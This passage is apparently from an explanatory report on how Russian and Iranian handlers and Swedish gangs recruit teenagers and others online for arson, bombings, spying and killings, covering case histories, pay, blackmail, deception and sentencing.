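A few weeks later a railway worker caught some of the boys trying to start another fire, and they quickly named everyone in the group. Recruiting through friends had helped Sania, as it had the handler in the Leyton case, but it also meant that one arrest exposed all the boys, though not Sania, whom prosecutors are still investigating. Vitalii had never been in touch with Sania. He spent over a year in detention because his family could not raise bail of about $6,000, some 260 times what he had earned.

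The boys have partly admitted guilt, and their trial continues. Their lawyer told Reuters that they could not have known they might be working for Russia. Prosecutors say the boys had repeatedly heard warnings about Russian recruiters, including about railway sabotage.

In Odesa, a 17-year-old set fire to a camouflage-painted car after someone offered him around $200 to burn a military vehicle. The car belonged to Serhiy Komarenko, a civilian who rents out cars. The boy photographed the fire and was never paid, Komarenko said in The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025). A handler might not notice from a photograph that the car was civilian, or might not care. Russian-run social media accounts present these fires as the work of a Ukrainian underground that opposes the war, and a camouflaged civilian car serves that purpose nearly as well as an army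 vehicle.

Unpaid wages can also keep a recruit working. The BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* describes a 17-year-old it calls Vlad, who was looking for remote work when a man named Roman contacted him on Telegram. Roman first sent him to collect a grenade and paid him $30 even though it wasn't there. Vlad then set fire to a conscription centre's van, but received only about $100 of the $1,500 he had been promised. Roman said he would pay the rest if Vlad planted a bomb in another van, in the western city of Rivne.

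Roman gave Vlad increasingly serious tasks and left him waiting for money he was owed. Paying $30 for the failed errand made Roman look reliable. Holding back $1,400 after the fire gave Vlad the same reason to carry on that Lavrynovych may have had in London. Vlad travelled 500 miles to plant the bomb in July 2025, but SBU officers were watching and stopped the attack. When the BBC interviewed him that autumn, he was awaiting trial on terrorism charges.

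### Recruits killed by their own task

In February 2025 a 15-year-old schoolboy took a taxi to a National Guard unit in the Kharkiv region, carrying a bomb in a sports bag. It exploded as he handed the bag to a soldier, killing them both. An unemployed woman from Kharkiv had built the bomb after answering an offer of "easy money" on Telegram. A court sentenced her to 12 years in prison for aiding a fatal terrorist act and for explosives offences, taking into account her cooperation and her three young children.

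The SBU alleges that Russian handlers followed the boy's journey remotely and set off the bomb when he arrived. The woman's conviction establishes her part, but it doesn't by itself show who triggered the explosion. If a handler did trigger it during the handover, that person could hardly have expected the boy to survive.

The handler's intention is less clear in a case from the following month. On 11 March 2025, two college friends aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, when it exploded. The explosion killed the 17-year-old and injured two passers-by, and the 15-year-old lost both legs. The boys had made the bomb themselves after someone promised them money.

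The SBU says the handlers deliberately blew up both boys, and warns that Russian services now get rid of recruits as unnecessary witnesses. But *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, an article by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), says the bomb went off prematurely. A second bomb, which the boys had left in a rented flat, exploded at the same moment, which supports the SBU's account. Two accidents at once would be very unlikely, so if that detail is right, somebody probably sent a signal to both bombs.

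But a handler who wanted to hit the intended target would have waited until the boys had placed the bomb. Either the handler cared more about silencing them than about the attack, or the signal was a mistake. The SBU has a reason to prefer the first explanation, because it can then warn young Ukrainians that anyone who asks them to carry a bag to a police station wants to kill them, which is useful even if some of the deaths were accidents. The BBC put the allegation to the Russian embassy in London, which replied that such practices were a "trademark" of the Ukrainian services.

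Some couriers apparently did not know they were carrying a bomb. On 14 February 2025 a 42-year-old woman put a bag down beside a group of soldiers outside a café in Mykolaiv, in southern Ukraine. The explosion killed her and three of the soldiers. Her contact had told her she was delivering money, according to New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon*, and a group of teenagers had made the bomb, so the work was divided much as in the parcel plot.

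Russian media then suggested that she was a mother avenging her only son, who had died in the war after Ukraine forcibly mobilised him. New Lines Magazine reports that her child was alive, in a nearby hostel. If she had survived, she could have contradicted the story. A dead courier also can't identify the handler or ask for the fee, so a handler who expects the courier to die can promise any amount.

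News of these deaths may work against the handler by frightening other recruits. V, a 15-year-old in Kharkiv who built a bomb in late 2024, told IWPR that he feared the people instructing him would detonate it in his hands. They had offered him $7,000 on top of his original $1,000 to set up a camera near a police station. Despite his fear, he left the bomb near the station and narrowly escaped when it exploded almost at once.

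### Pay, deception and blackmail

Recruiters most often use money to persuade people. About 80% of recruited minors carried out their tasks for payment, according to an analysis by a Ukrainian charity and the Prosecutor General's office, cited in InternetUA's *Від «легкого заробітку» до вбивства військових* (2026). Political sympathy seems to matter little. A prosecutor in Kharkiv told IWPR that only one of the minors under investigation there had expressed pro-Russian views.

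Pay only works on people who are willing to do the job for some price. Raising the offer brings in a few more. Deception and blackmail can reach some of those who still refuse, because neither requires the recruit to agree to commit a crime for money.

| Lever | What the handler changes | Example | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The reward for agreeing | Vlad, promised $1,500 to burn a van | Fear of prison, or doubt that the money will come |
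| Deception | What the recruit thinks the task is, or who wants it done | A girl told that she was helping to catch a corrupt policeman | Looking in the package, or asking someone else about the story |
| Blackmail | The cost of refusing | A girl threatened with the release of intimate photographs | Telling a parent or the police about the threat |

The girl in the second example, whom IWPR calls M, was 15. She had joined a Telegram group that offered $1,000 to $3,000, but refused the work when she learned it was arson. The recruiter then offered her a chance to help expose a policeman who took bribes. She set up a phone to film a police station in Kharkiv and put a package in a rubbish bin beside it. She says she thought the package contained a listening device. It contained a bomb, and the explosion narrowly missed two police officers and two other people.

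Most recruitment conversations would have ended when M refused. The recruiter instead appealed to the honesty behind her refusal, because someone who disapproves of crime may be glad to help catch a criminal. If her account is true, offering her more money for arson would not have worked.

Recruiters can deceive people about who they are working for even when the recruits know what the task is. Serhiy Shalaiev, a Ukrainian soldier, pleaded guilty to shooting dead Demyan Hanul, a nationalist campaigner, in Odesa in March 2025. Prosecutors believe that a man posing as an SBU officer had promised him a job with the service for the killing. Shalaiev knew he was committing murder, but on this account he thought his own country wanted it, which might persuade a man who would refuse to kill for Russia. Investigators told The Irish Times that they had seen the same method in several other cases,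 though they have not identified the man who contacted Shalaiev.

The girl in the third example was 14 and lived in Ternopil, in western Ukraine. New Lines Magazine reports that she turned down an offer of money on Telegram, after which Russian agents hacked her phone and threatened to publish intimate photographs of her. She then built a bomb and tried to leave it near a police station, where the SBU detained her. The threat could work even if she didn't want the money or believe in the cause, as long as she feared the photographs being published more than she feared planting the bomb. A frightened 14-year-old is poorly placed to judge how bad planting a bomb would be.

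A handler with no photographs to use against a recruit can threaten to expose a serious task the recruit has already done, according to an SBU counterintelligence officer in *Inside the shadow war between Russia and Ukraine that exploits teens*, a Washington Post report. Giving recruits gradually more serious tasks therefore incriminates them as well as testing them. D, a 15-year-old from Kharkiv, told IWPR that he earned about $10 for posting an advert and twice that for graffiti about President Zelensky. He was then offered $240 to burn railway equipment, with a threat to harm his father if he refused.

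Handlers also combine blackmail with a false identity. In October 2026 the SBU said that Russian services had posed as the SBU and blackmailed teenagers into burning a logistics company's lorries in the Kyiv region (24 Kanal, *Російські спецслужби під виглядом СБУ шантажем змусили підлітків вчинити диверсії на Київщині*, 2026). A teenager who believes the SBU is making the threats may see no point in reporting them to the authorities.

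A handler used several of these methods in a single day on Vika, an unemployed 18-year-old in Mykolaiv. She had agreed to take a package to a police station for $2,500. On the way to collect it, she wanted to back out and texted her boyfriend, a soldier, that she had almost made "a fatal mistake". The handler began threatening her. When she set off again, he praised her and raised the fee to $3,000. When SBU officers stopped her near the police station and asked what she was carrying, she said it might be an explosive.

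A more disturbing case involves emotional attachment. Police say that a 14-year-old girl in Rivne poisoned and strangled a soldier in January 2026 while her handler watched on a video call. She allegedly believed that she was helping a Russian man she had met on Telegram, who had promised to get her to occupied territory. Two months earlier, she had allegedly burned a military car for $1,000 that she was promised but never paid. If so, she continued the relationship after being cheated, perhaps because she no longer wanted money from it. Her case has gone to court.

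Most of the people who describe these threats and lies are defendants, who have an obvious reason to say that somebody tricked or frightened them. Their accounts are more credible where messages back them up, or where, as in Ternopil, investigators reportedly allege blackmail too. It would also be surprising if handlers who can choose freely between payment, threats and lies used only payment, the one method that costs them money.

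Blackmail carries a risk that pay does not, because it gives the recruit a strong motive to seek help. InternetUA's *РФ вербує українських підлітків для диверсій* (2026) reports that by December 2026, 285 children had gone to the police with their parents to report attempts to recruit them. Police do not say how many of them had received threats. A handler can send everyone the same offer of cash for arson, but deception takes more time because each recruit needs a story that suits them and someone to keep it going.

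### Fires and fraud in Russia

Russian officials accuse Ukraine of recruiting people in much the same way. In October 2026 the Investigative Committee, Russia's main criminal investigation agency, said that 196 teenagers had committed terrorist crimes, 2.2 times as many as before, and that recruiters had found them in online games and chats (Kommersant, *В России удвоилось число подростков, совершивших теракты*, 2026). The agency's transport branches alone had sent 57 people aged 14 to 17 to court that year, accused of setting fire to transport infrastructure, mobile phone masts and other sites on Ukrainian orders (Govorit Moskva, *В 21 регионе России пресекли террористическую деятельность 57 подростков*).

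According to RFE/RL's *ФСБ отчиталась о подростках, завербованных в "Дайвинчике"* (2026), the FSB reported 56 arrests in a year of people aged 12 to 24 whom recruiters had met through a dating service. Russia's Supreme Court says that one in four people convicted of sabotage since 2022 was 16 or 17, which is close to the share of minors among the SBU's recruits. Although these two figures measure different things, their similarity may mean that teenagers are equally easy to hire on both sides of the border.

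Some of the adults arrested in Russia were victims of telephone fraud. Waves of arson hit army recruitment offices in the summer of 2023, and bank branches and post offices were among the targets in December 2024. Russian police describe a pattern in which callers posing as bank staff or security officers persuade someone, often a pensioner, to hand over their savings, then say that attacking a particular building will help catch the thieves or recover the money. Other callers threaten the victim with prosecution.

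The theft makes the victim more likely to agree to the second request. A person who has lost everything wants to believe they can get the money back, much as Vlad wanted the $1,400 Roman owed him. The victim has also followed the caller's instructions once before, and admitting that the second story is false means admitting that the savings are gone.

An ordinary thief gains nothing from burning down a bank after emptying a customer's account, so the attacks suggest that somebody involved has a political motive. That could be a Ukrainian intelligence service, or fraudsters in Ukraine who hate Russia and act on their own. A victim who knows only a voice on the phone can't tell investigators which.

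Independent outlets have established less than Russian officials claim. The BBC notes reports of Ukrainian recruiters using Telegram for sabotage in Russia, but says it is very hard to verify who is behind particular attacks. The Washington Post points out that Russian authorities rarely produce evidence and that the FSB, which is known for coercion, often films confessions. The SBU did not answer when Reuters asked about the accusations, and both governments deny running such operations. Ukrainian investigators have been more open, and their cases can be checked against published verdicts. However, the BBC could not independently confirm the Russian state's role in the attacks inside Ukraine either.

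The Kremlin has its own reasons for stressing Telegram's role in the attacks. In July 2026, while Russian authorities were restricting the app, the FSB charged its founder, Pavel Durov, with aiding terrorism. It accused the company of failing to remove channels that Ukrainian services allegedly used to organise sabotage and fraud, according to OCCRP's *Russia Charges Telegram Founder Durov With Aiding Terrorism* (2026).

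### The network that began hiring in the EU

In July 2026 Vot Tak published an investigation into a network of Telegram accounts that recruits people for attacks in Ukraine. Its reporters followed the network for more than six months, posing as job seekers. They counted more than 20 million adverts since the start of the year, most in Russian- and Ukrainian-language job chats. On 12 May, about 10,000 nearly identical posts gave the same contact, an account called Jan Pol.

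Short-lived intermediary accounts post the adverts, which promise simple technical work and never mention sabotage. But Jan Pol's first message said openly that the work was illegal and included a price list. The vague advert gets people to write in, and the frank reply then puts off anyone who isn't interested before a recruiter has spent much time on them. New recruits can also earn $100 for each person they bring in.

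In autumn 2025 only one of the four recruiters in contact with a Vot Tak reporter would pay for sabotage outside Ukraine. By May 2026 the standard price list mentioned operations in Europe. The reporters received these offers for work in the EU:

| Country | Task offered | Promised fee |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Burning a NATO military vehicle | $1,500 |
| Lithuania | Filming drones supposedly launched at Russia | $500 |
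| Latvia | Burning the Riga office of Viche, a Ukrainian community organisation | $3,000 |
| Poland | Scouting and then burning a site linked to Ukraine | $3,000 |

The arson fees resemble those the BBC had seen for Ukraine, where one recruiter offered $1,500 to burn a post office and $3,000 to burn a bank. The reporters never carried out a task, so the offers do not show what a successful arsonist would have received. The difference between offer and payment can be large, as it was with Vlad's $100.

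In Riga, the recruiter first said the target was a political party's office and only later named the Ukrainian organisation. He had photographs and a video of the building, so somebody had probably already scouted it. Lrytas' *Perspėja* (2026) reports that a recruiter in Czechia wanted someone to buy components that could be used in bombs. A month later, a fire damaged a company in Pardubice that made drones for Ukraine. One theory is that Russia was involved in the fire, but no public evidence connects the fire to the recruiter.

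Some methods that work in Ukraine will work poorly in other countries. A Lithuanian teenager has little reason to obey someone posing as the SBU. A Ukrainian refugee might obey, and the recruiter who offered $1,500 for a NATO vehicle thought he was writing to a Ukrainian living in Lithuania. He also said he spent 18 hours a day answering messages and earned $15,000 a month. Recruiters exaggerate, but if that figure is roughly right, he made more in a month than most of his recruits could expect to earn from several fires.

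The SBU attributes the network to Russian intelligence and says the campaign has run since 2023. The best independent sign of a link is the timing of the recruiter's request for drone footage. He made it on 15 May 2026, four days before Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service publicly claimed that Ukraine was preparing to launch drones from the Baltic states. He may have known about the claim in advance, or he may have picked up a story already circulating in Russia. Vot Tak asked the security services of Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Czechia and the United States about recruits on their territory, but none gave specific information, so it is unclear how many people in the EU have taken up the offers.

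## Israelis hired online by Iranian intelligence

Like the Ukrainian teenagers, Israelis who take jobs from Iranian handlers are working for a state at war with their own country. Loyalty ought to make them hard to hire, yet police arrested close to 100 Israelis in two years on suspicion of working for Iran, as the Israeli news site Mako reported in October 2026. They include Jews and Arabs, religious students, immigrants from the former Soviet Union, serving soldiers and a 13-year-old boy whom a handler asked to photograph an air-defence battery. (Iran has also reportedly used Swedish gangs for attacks in Europe.)

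On 6 December 2026 the police and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, announced that they had arrested six more people in November, all in their twenties and one of them a soldier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*. Mako also reports 197 indictments since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, but that figure covers spying and other help for any enemy, so the number for Iran alone is lower. By October 2026, courts had sentenced only eight of the people accused of working for Iran.

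A hundred suspects is not many in a country of about ten million. A much larger number of people may well have ignored a handler's message out of loyalty. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli couple indicted in Iranian plot to assassinate Israeli officials*, a senior Shin Bet official said that many citizens had reported suspicious contacts but gave no figure.

Loyalty also protects people from recruitment only if they know whom they are working for. Handlers often used Israeli-sounding names, and many of the first jobs involved spraying slogans against the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, which a recruit could easily take for domestic politics. Some recruits knew they were working for Iran and carried on. Mako concludes from the indictments that most recruits wanted quick money and did not set out to betray their country.

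### Alexander Granovsky and the nine cars

Alexander Granovsky, a 29-year-old from Petah Tikva, near Tel Aviv, began writing to an Iranian handler on Telegram in late November 2024. He had a record of drugs, violence and theft, according to i24NEWS's *Petah Tikva resident suspected of spying for Iran*, and told investigators, "I need money – they pay and I do it." He later pleaded guilty. Ynet's Hebrew report of the judgment describes these tasks, in roughly this order:

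| Task | Pay | What Granovsky did |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying slogans against Netanyahu | Hundreds of shekels | Did it |
| Burning vehicles | €900 for some of them | Burned nine cars |
| Buying a pistol | Not reported | Said he would shoot at houses but would not kill or wound anyone |
| Photographing the neighbourhood of Benny Gantz, a former defence minister | Not reported | Did it |
| Photographing two power stations | Not reported | Photographed one from a distance; left the other when the handler would not pay extra |
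| Buying army uniforms | Not reported | Bought them, then said they had been stolen |
| Making petrol bombs | Not reported | Agreed, then backed out because the instructions were in Ukrainian |
| Finding other recruits | Not reported | Passed on details of two people with criminal records |

He received thousands of dollars in all, according to *13.5 שנות מאסר* (Hacohen, 2026), though i24NEWS reports that he did some jobs for free. He repeatedly asked for more and bigger tasks, and suggested some himself. He would not burn a police car or an ambulance because, he said, he was afraid.

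Granovsky may have been telling the truth about the uniforms and the Ukrainian video or making excuses, and a handler in another country would struggle to tell which. Some of the work he completed had little value as intelligence. JNS's *Israeli to be indicted for spying on Gantz for Iran* points out that Gantz's address and detailed pictures of his street were already on Google. Granovsky's photographs may have been more useful as a test of whether he would target a named person.

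Police and the Shin Bet arrested Granovsky on 15 December, about three weeks after the first contact, following a joint investigation reported by The Jerusalem Post. He had been setting fires or gathering information almost daily. He had also sprayed "Children of Ruhollah" on some of the cars, after Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's late supreme leader. Such a slogan spreads fear by advertising who is behind a fire, which served the handler, but it also helps detectives connect the fires, which put Granovsky at risk.

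### Vladimir Verhovsky and the scientist

Vladimir Verhovsky, 35, had moved to Israel from Ukraine eight years before his 2024 arrest. His handler, "Eli", claimed to be an Israeli living in Canada. The indictment, described in Ynetnews' *Retired banker or scientist?*, lists payments in unusual detail. These are still allegations, but prosecutors say Verhovsky confessed to the actions and that his Telegram messages match the confession.

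| Task | Pay | What Verhovsky allegedly did |
|---|---|---|
| Saying he wanted to earn money | $10 | Said yes |
| Spraying "LEHI", the name of a Jewish militant group of the 1940s | $30 a time | Sprayed it in four places |
| Switching to another phone | $200 | Did it |
| Finding a man in Tel Aviv from a photograph | Paid, amount not reported | Questioned neighbours and knocked on a door, but nobody answered |
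| Hiding two containers and a tracking device near a cemetery | $100 | Did it and sent photographs |
| Spraying "Netanyahu=Hitler" | Paid, amount not reported | Did it repeatedly |
| Filming protests | Paid, amount not reported | Sent a video he had made several days earlier |
| Killing a scientist | $100,000 promised | Collected a handgun and ammunition |

The tasks did not get steadily more serious. Verhovsky went looking for the man in the photograph on 19 September, before the job with the containers and the second round of graffiti. The payments with known amounts total $430, and the $100,000 later offered for the murder was more than 230 times that. Eli's record of paying $30 for graffiti gave Verhovsky little reason to believe Eli would pay $100,000, especially to someone who would by then be wanted for murder.

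Verhovsky took a taxi to Modiin to collect the gun, and security forces arrested him when he got home. The timing suggests they were already watching him and let him collect it, which would have strengthened the case against him. He says he never meant to kill the scientist. Luis Murillo said much the same about the fires he was sent to set in Romania, but fetching a gun and 15 bullets is stronger evidence of intent than taking photographs.

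Somebody must have left the gun in Modiin, so Eli probably had at least one other helper in Israel. But he may have had poor information about his targets. The flat he sent Verhovsky to belonged to a retired bank employee in his eighties, whose son said his father had nothing to do with security. If Eli had the wrong address, a more determined recruit could have attacked an unrelated person.

Some recruits went further than recycling an old protest video and faked whole attacks. In September 2026 a Jerusalem court convicted four men from the Beit Safafa neighbourhood in a case about an alleged plot to kill a nuclear scientist, though none of them was convicted of planning the killing. One of the four, Muhammad Taha, admitted arranging for a stun grenade to be thrown at an empty house and filming it to look like an attack on a Jewish home, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian assassination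 plot on Israeli nuclear scientist ends in convictions*. Another helped obtain a false police number plate for a video of a supposed attack on a patrol car. The trial of three others continues.

As with the camouflaged civilian car in Odesa, a fake like Taha's may still suit a handler who mainly wants frightening footage.

### Whether small tasks change people

Most suspects began with small, innocuous tasks that gradually became more serious, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli man indicted for carrying out activities on behalf of Iranian agents*. The graffiti may have led to the arson. A recruit who has followed a stranger's instructions for two weeks may get used to it, and each payment makes the next request look safer.

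But the same pattern would appear even if small tasks made nobody more willing to commit serious crimes. Suppose 100 people agree to spray a wall for $30 each, and ten of them would have burned a car from the start for enough money. The handler then offers all 100 money to burn a car, and those ten accept. All ten arsonists started with graffiti, but it didn't make them any more willing to burn a car. Escalating in stages would still be useful to the handler, who has spent $3,000 on graffiti to find ten arsonists and has seen each one follow instructions.

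Separating these explanations would require comparing people offered arson jobs immediately with similar people offered them after doing some graffiti. Nobody can run that experiment, but the individual cases give some hints.

Granovsky seems to have been willing from the start. He had a violent past, moved from slogans to arson within days and kept asking for more. Israel National News reports that prosecutors also say Ami Gaidarov, a 22-year-old from Haifa, acted on his own initiative. He allegedly received about 100,000 shekels for tasks that included making explosives. Dylan Earl, who organised the Leyton fire, didn't need small tasks either.

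Several others would not do certain tasks, even when asked repeatedly. A man named Kitov told his handler, "I can only do graffiti," and asked about the pay, according to Ynetnews' *Petah Tikva man charged with spying for Iran*. The pay was $40 for graffiti and $2 for each flyer he put up. The handler also asked for photographs of military bases and the Shin Bet director's home, but Kitov never took them.

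Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old religious student, put up posters, hid cash and arranged threatening packages for an account called "Anna Elena". Ynetnews' *Beit Shemesh yeshiva student who spied for Iran sentenced to three years* reports that he hired two other people for some of this work but refused to commit murder or arson. Anna Elena offered him $500 per car window broken at a demonstration and $3,000 per car set on fire. When he asked whether to go to left-wing or right-wing protests, Anna Elena said it didn't matter.

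Artyom Zolotarev, 33, from northern Israel, may be the best example of a recruit who changed. He sprayed graffiti dozens of times for a total of $2,800. After reading about the arrests of other Israelis, he realised that his handler might be Iranian and refused further jobs, including arson and murder. According to JNS's *Israeli indicted for acting on behalf of Iran for thousands of dollars*, the handler then offered him $2,000 to burn a car in Haifa, and he did it. He later burned another car for a second handler.

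Habit may have weakened Zolotarev's resistance, but the $2,000 explains his decision at least as well. Michaeli (2024) reports that he still turned down $125,000 for a murder. He may also have thought he was already in trouble. A recruit who learns that he has been working for Iran can earn more by continuing, and stopping won't undo the crime he has already committed. Israel National News reports that another recruit, Lachovitz, carried on after he understood who his handler was, and the same reasoning could explain why. The early tasks matter here because they leave the recruit with less to lose, even if his character hasn't changed.

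Psychologists have studied a milder version of this, called "foot in the door". In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly road-safety sign on their front lawns. About three quarters of those who had earlier agreed to display a tiny sign said yes, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had received no earlier request. The researchers had decided at random whom to ask for the small favour, so the favour itself must have made the difference.

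I would not carry that result over to arson.

The usual explanation is that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as helpful, whereas someone who sprays a wall for $30 can think he did it only for the money. Putting up a lawn sign also risks embarrassment at most, not prison.

Sorting seems to explain more of these cases than gradual change does. But police records make escalation look more common than it is, because they mostly leave out people who stopped early. Someone who sprays one wall and then blocks the handler is less likely to be caught than someone who burns nine cars.

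### Sentences and warnings

In September 2026 a court in Lod sentenced Granovsky to 13 and a half years, the longest sentence so far, approving a term the prosecution and defence had agreed. His lawyers said he had wanted money for drugs and had refused to hurt people. Judge Merav Grinberg did not accept his lack of ideology as a mitigating factor and said heavy sentences should deter others, according to the Russian-language site Israelinfo. She did give him credit for pleading guilty.

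Tahrir Safadi, a student from the Golan Heights who passed on information about tank movements, was sentenced to 11 years. Ynetnews' *Israeli sentenced to 10 years in prison for spying for Iran* reports that Moti Maman, a 72-year-old businessman, got 10 years, but he had travelled to Iran, so his case was not purely online. Stern got three years, although prosecutors had asked for seven. The gap between Stern's sentence and Granovsky's gives a recruit who knows about it some reason to stop before arson.

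The Shin Bet and police have also warned Israelis not to do jobs for unidentified contacts and asked them to report such offers. Zolotarev's case suggests that publicity about arrests can deter people, since it made him refuse at first, but that $2,000 can overcome that deterrence. News of his arrest came out on 9 December 2024, while Granovsky was still working for his handler.

It is much harder to say whether warnings and sentences have reduced recruitment overall. Mako describes waves of arrests, first in autumn 2024 and later around Israel's military operations against Iran. More arrests could mean more willing recruits, more effort by Iran or better detective work, and nobody knows how many people saw an offer and ignored it. The long sentences are also recent. Granovsky's came 21 months after his arrest, so most people arrested so far made their choice before they could have heard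 of it.

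## Swedish gangs that hire teenagers for shootings and bombings

Swedish criminal networks advertise shootings, bombings and arson in groups on Snapchat, Telegram and WhatsApp, and teenagers take the jobs. The posts use coded language and emojis and call the attacks "missions". OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) reports offers of up to €20,000 to children as young as 13. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls this trade "violence as a service", meaning attacks that clients order and pay for.

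A Swedish gang leader can use an existing market of people who find shooters, fetch guns and pay for taxis, whereas Iranian handlers had to find their Israeli recruits one at a time and supply whatever the job needed. The best-known network in this market is Foxtrot, which was fighting a breakaway group in autumn 2023.

### Who orders, recruits, supplies and shoots

Europol distinguishes four roles in these attacks. The instigator orders the attack and pays for it, usually from another country. The recruiter looks for someone willing to do it, the enabler arranges weapons, transport and money, and the perpetrator carries it out. Europol believes splitting the work this way makes instigators harder to trace and young people easier to manipulate, according to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*.

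The perpetrator usually knows the least about who is behind the crime. An ABC News investigation by Katersky, Pezenik and colleagues (2026), *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'*, reports that the minor who pulls the trigger has no idea who hired him. Enablers may not know much more, since networks sometimes hire them in group chats for a single errand. Someone who books a taxi needs a time and an address, but not the client's name. The recruiter deals with people on both sides, and so is probably the most useful person for the police to catch after the instigator.

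The roles were less separate in a case from the Foxtrot feud. On 12 October 2023, a 16-year-old used an automatic weapon to shoot his way through the patio door of a house in Västberga, south of Stockholm. He killed a father of two and wounded the mother and the two-year-old in her arms. The next night he killed two women in a house in Tullinge. The table combines the court's account, Södertörns tingsrätt's *Sammanfattning dom i mål B 15631-23* (2024), with ages and sentences reported by The Local, an English-language news site.

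| Europol's role | Who filled it | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | A boy of 15 | 10 years in prison |
| Recruiter | Nobody convicted in this role | None |
| Enabler | A girl who fetched the gun and ammunition | 2 years 2 months in youth detention |
| Enabler | A man, 22 at sentencing, who paid for the taxis | 16 years in prison |
| Perpetrator | A boy of 16 | 12 years in prison |

The man who paid for the taxis got the longest sentence, presumably because he was the only adult. The court held that neither shooting could have happened without what he and the girl did.

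The instigator, who was 15, was younger than the gunman. He was also closely involved, since the court convicted him and the girl of jointly possessing the gun as well. The court linked the shootings to a conflict inside a criminal network. A 15-year-old is unlikely to have been running one side of that conflict, so he may have been an intermediary who passed on someone else's order.

### Wrong victims

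The family in Västberga had nothing to do with gang crime. They shared a surname with a criminal, and whoever chose the house seems to have confused the two. In Tullinge the family was related to a gang criminal, but the gunman shot whomever he found at home.

According to police and court records, a 16-year-old boy who owed money carried out a killing in Stockholm in March 2025. Another teenager he knew had offered to let him into encrypted chat groups where he could get criminal assignments, and he accepted one. Just after nine on a Sunday evening, he came up behind a group of boys who had left a gym and opened fire, though none of them was an intended target. He hit one in the thigh and killed another, Rio, who was also 16.

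Police arrested him less than an hour later, a few hundred feet away. He was waiting for a taxi that someone had ordered for him and still had the gun in his jacket. He told the court he did not remember pulling the trigger. According to Rio's mother, Anneli Berg, he admitted only that he had shot the wrong people and had done it for money because of his debt. The court sentenced him to nine and a half years in prison.

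This boy entered the market through personal contact, as the men at Leyton did, but that didn't help him recognise his target. A gang member who had grown up with the intended victim would probably have known that Rio was someone else. Europol warns that attackers increasingly know little about their victims or the surroundings, and that being hired at short notice leaves them less time to prepare.

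Inexperience can also endanger the attackers. In May 2023 two gunmen attacked a man in Solna, near Stockholm. One of them, aged 16 years and eight months, fell while struggling with the victim and accidentally shot his accomplice while getting up. He moved the accomplice away, then went back and killed the victim, who was on the ground. Sweden's Supreme Court noted in *Dom B 6596-24* (2025) that the accomplice might have died without medical care.

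If a recruit kills the wrong person, the instigator is worse off than if an arson recruit never turns up. The killing attracts as much police attention as killing the intended target would, and it warns that target. News reports can confirm a shooting, but by the time they name the victim it is too late to correct the mistake. Mistakes matter less in symbolic attacks, such as the burning of the civilian car in Odesa.

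### What draws them besides money

Europol told ABC News that offers in Sweden range from €3,000 to €40,000, but that recruits are often never paid, particularly if the police catch them. Andy Kraag, who heads Europol's centre for serious and organised crime, says most of these children get caught. If so, the typical recruit ends up in custody and may be paid nothing. Teenagers who accept €3,000 for a killing presumably don't understand this.

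Some teenagers also want to belong to a famous gang and be respected for it. In *Internasjonal innsats mot voldsoppdrag på nett* (2025), the Norwegian police name status and a sense of belonging as motives alongside money. Recruiters make the work sound less serious by using memes and turning tasks into games. Kraag says recruiters tell children the job is no different from the gaming they already do.

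Some Ukrainian teenagers kept working because they were owed wages, whereas a recruit in debt owes the money himself. The boy who killed Rio could not just walk away from his debt. Rio's mother wondered why he had not asked for help if he was so scared. Europol says that young recruits become trapped and often bring others around them into crime, according to The Brussels Times' *'Violence-as-a-service'*. A teenager who introduces a friend to a chat group may be trying to reduce what he owes, or he may just want company. Threats are harder to document than debt, partly because a threatened defendant has good reason to keep quiet.

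Gangs also benefit from the belief that courts punish minors lightly, which has been partly true. Until September 2026 Sweden could not prosecute anyone for a crime committed before the age of 15. For older children, the Supreme Court described these rough shares of an adult's sentence:

| Age at the time of the crime | Share of an adult's sentence | If an adult would get life |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | One fifth | About 3 years 7 months |
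| 16 | One quarter | About 4 years 6 months |
| 17 | One third | About 6 years |

The last column starts from 18 years because the court said judges should treat a life sentence as 18 years before applying the reduction for youth. But the court also recognised that if judges applied the reduction mechanically, a teenager would get the same sentence for several murders as for one.

Shortly before the murder, the Solna gunman had shot and wounded two people in an attack connected to a feud between Gothenburg gangs. An adult would have received 14 years for that attack. He was first sentenced to two years and two months in youth detention, after allowances for his age and time in custody. The Supreme Court later gave him eight years and ten months for all his crimes together, including the murder. A recruiter who tells a 16-year-old that he will soon be free after killing someone is therefore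 understating the risk, although a 14-year-old would not have gone to prison.

### Younger suspects and a lower age limit

In the first half of 2024, Swedish authorities suspected 93 children under 15 of committing or helping with a murder or attempted murder, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Arise News. Justice minister Gunnar Strömmer said more than 50 children under 15 faced court in 2025 on suspicion of murder or attempted murder, Daily Maverick (2026) reported. Courts could rule on whether such children had committed the crime but could not punish them.

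These figures don't show that the problem shrank between 2024 and 2025, since many suspects never reach court and the first figure also includes accomplices. They also don't count completed contract killings, which are much rarer. Europol's investigators have identified at least ten such killings by minors across Western Europe since April 2025, along with more than 100 other crimes involving children, such as bombings, kidnappings and stabbings.

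The Swedish government wanted to lower the age of criminal responsibility to 13 but dropped the plan in June 2026 because it lacked the votes. On 13 August parliament voted 281 to 66 to lower the age to 14 instead, CTV News reports. The new limit took effect on 10 September, three days before the general election, according to News Central's *Sweden Lowers Criminal Responsibility Age to 14*. It is temporary and applies only to particularly serious crimes.

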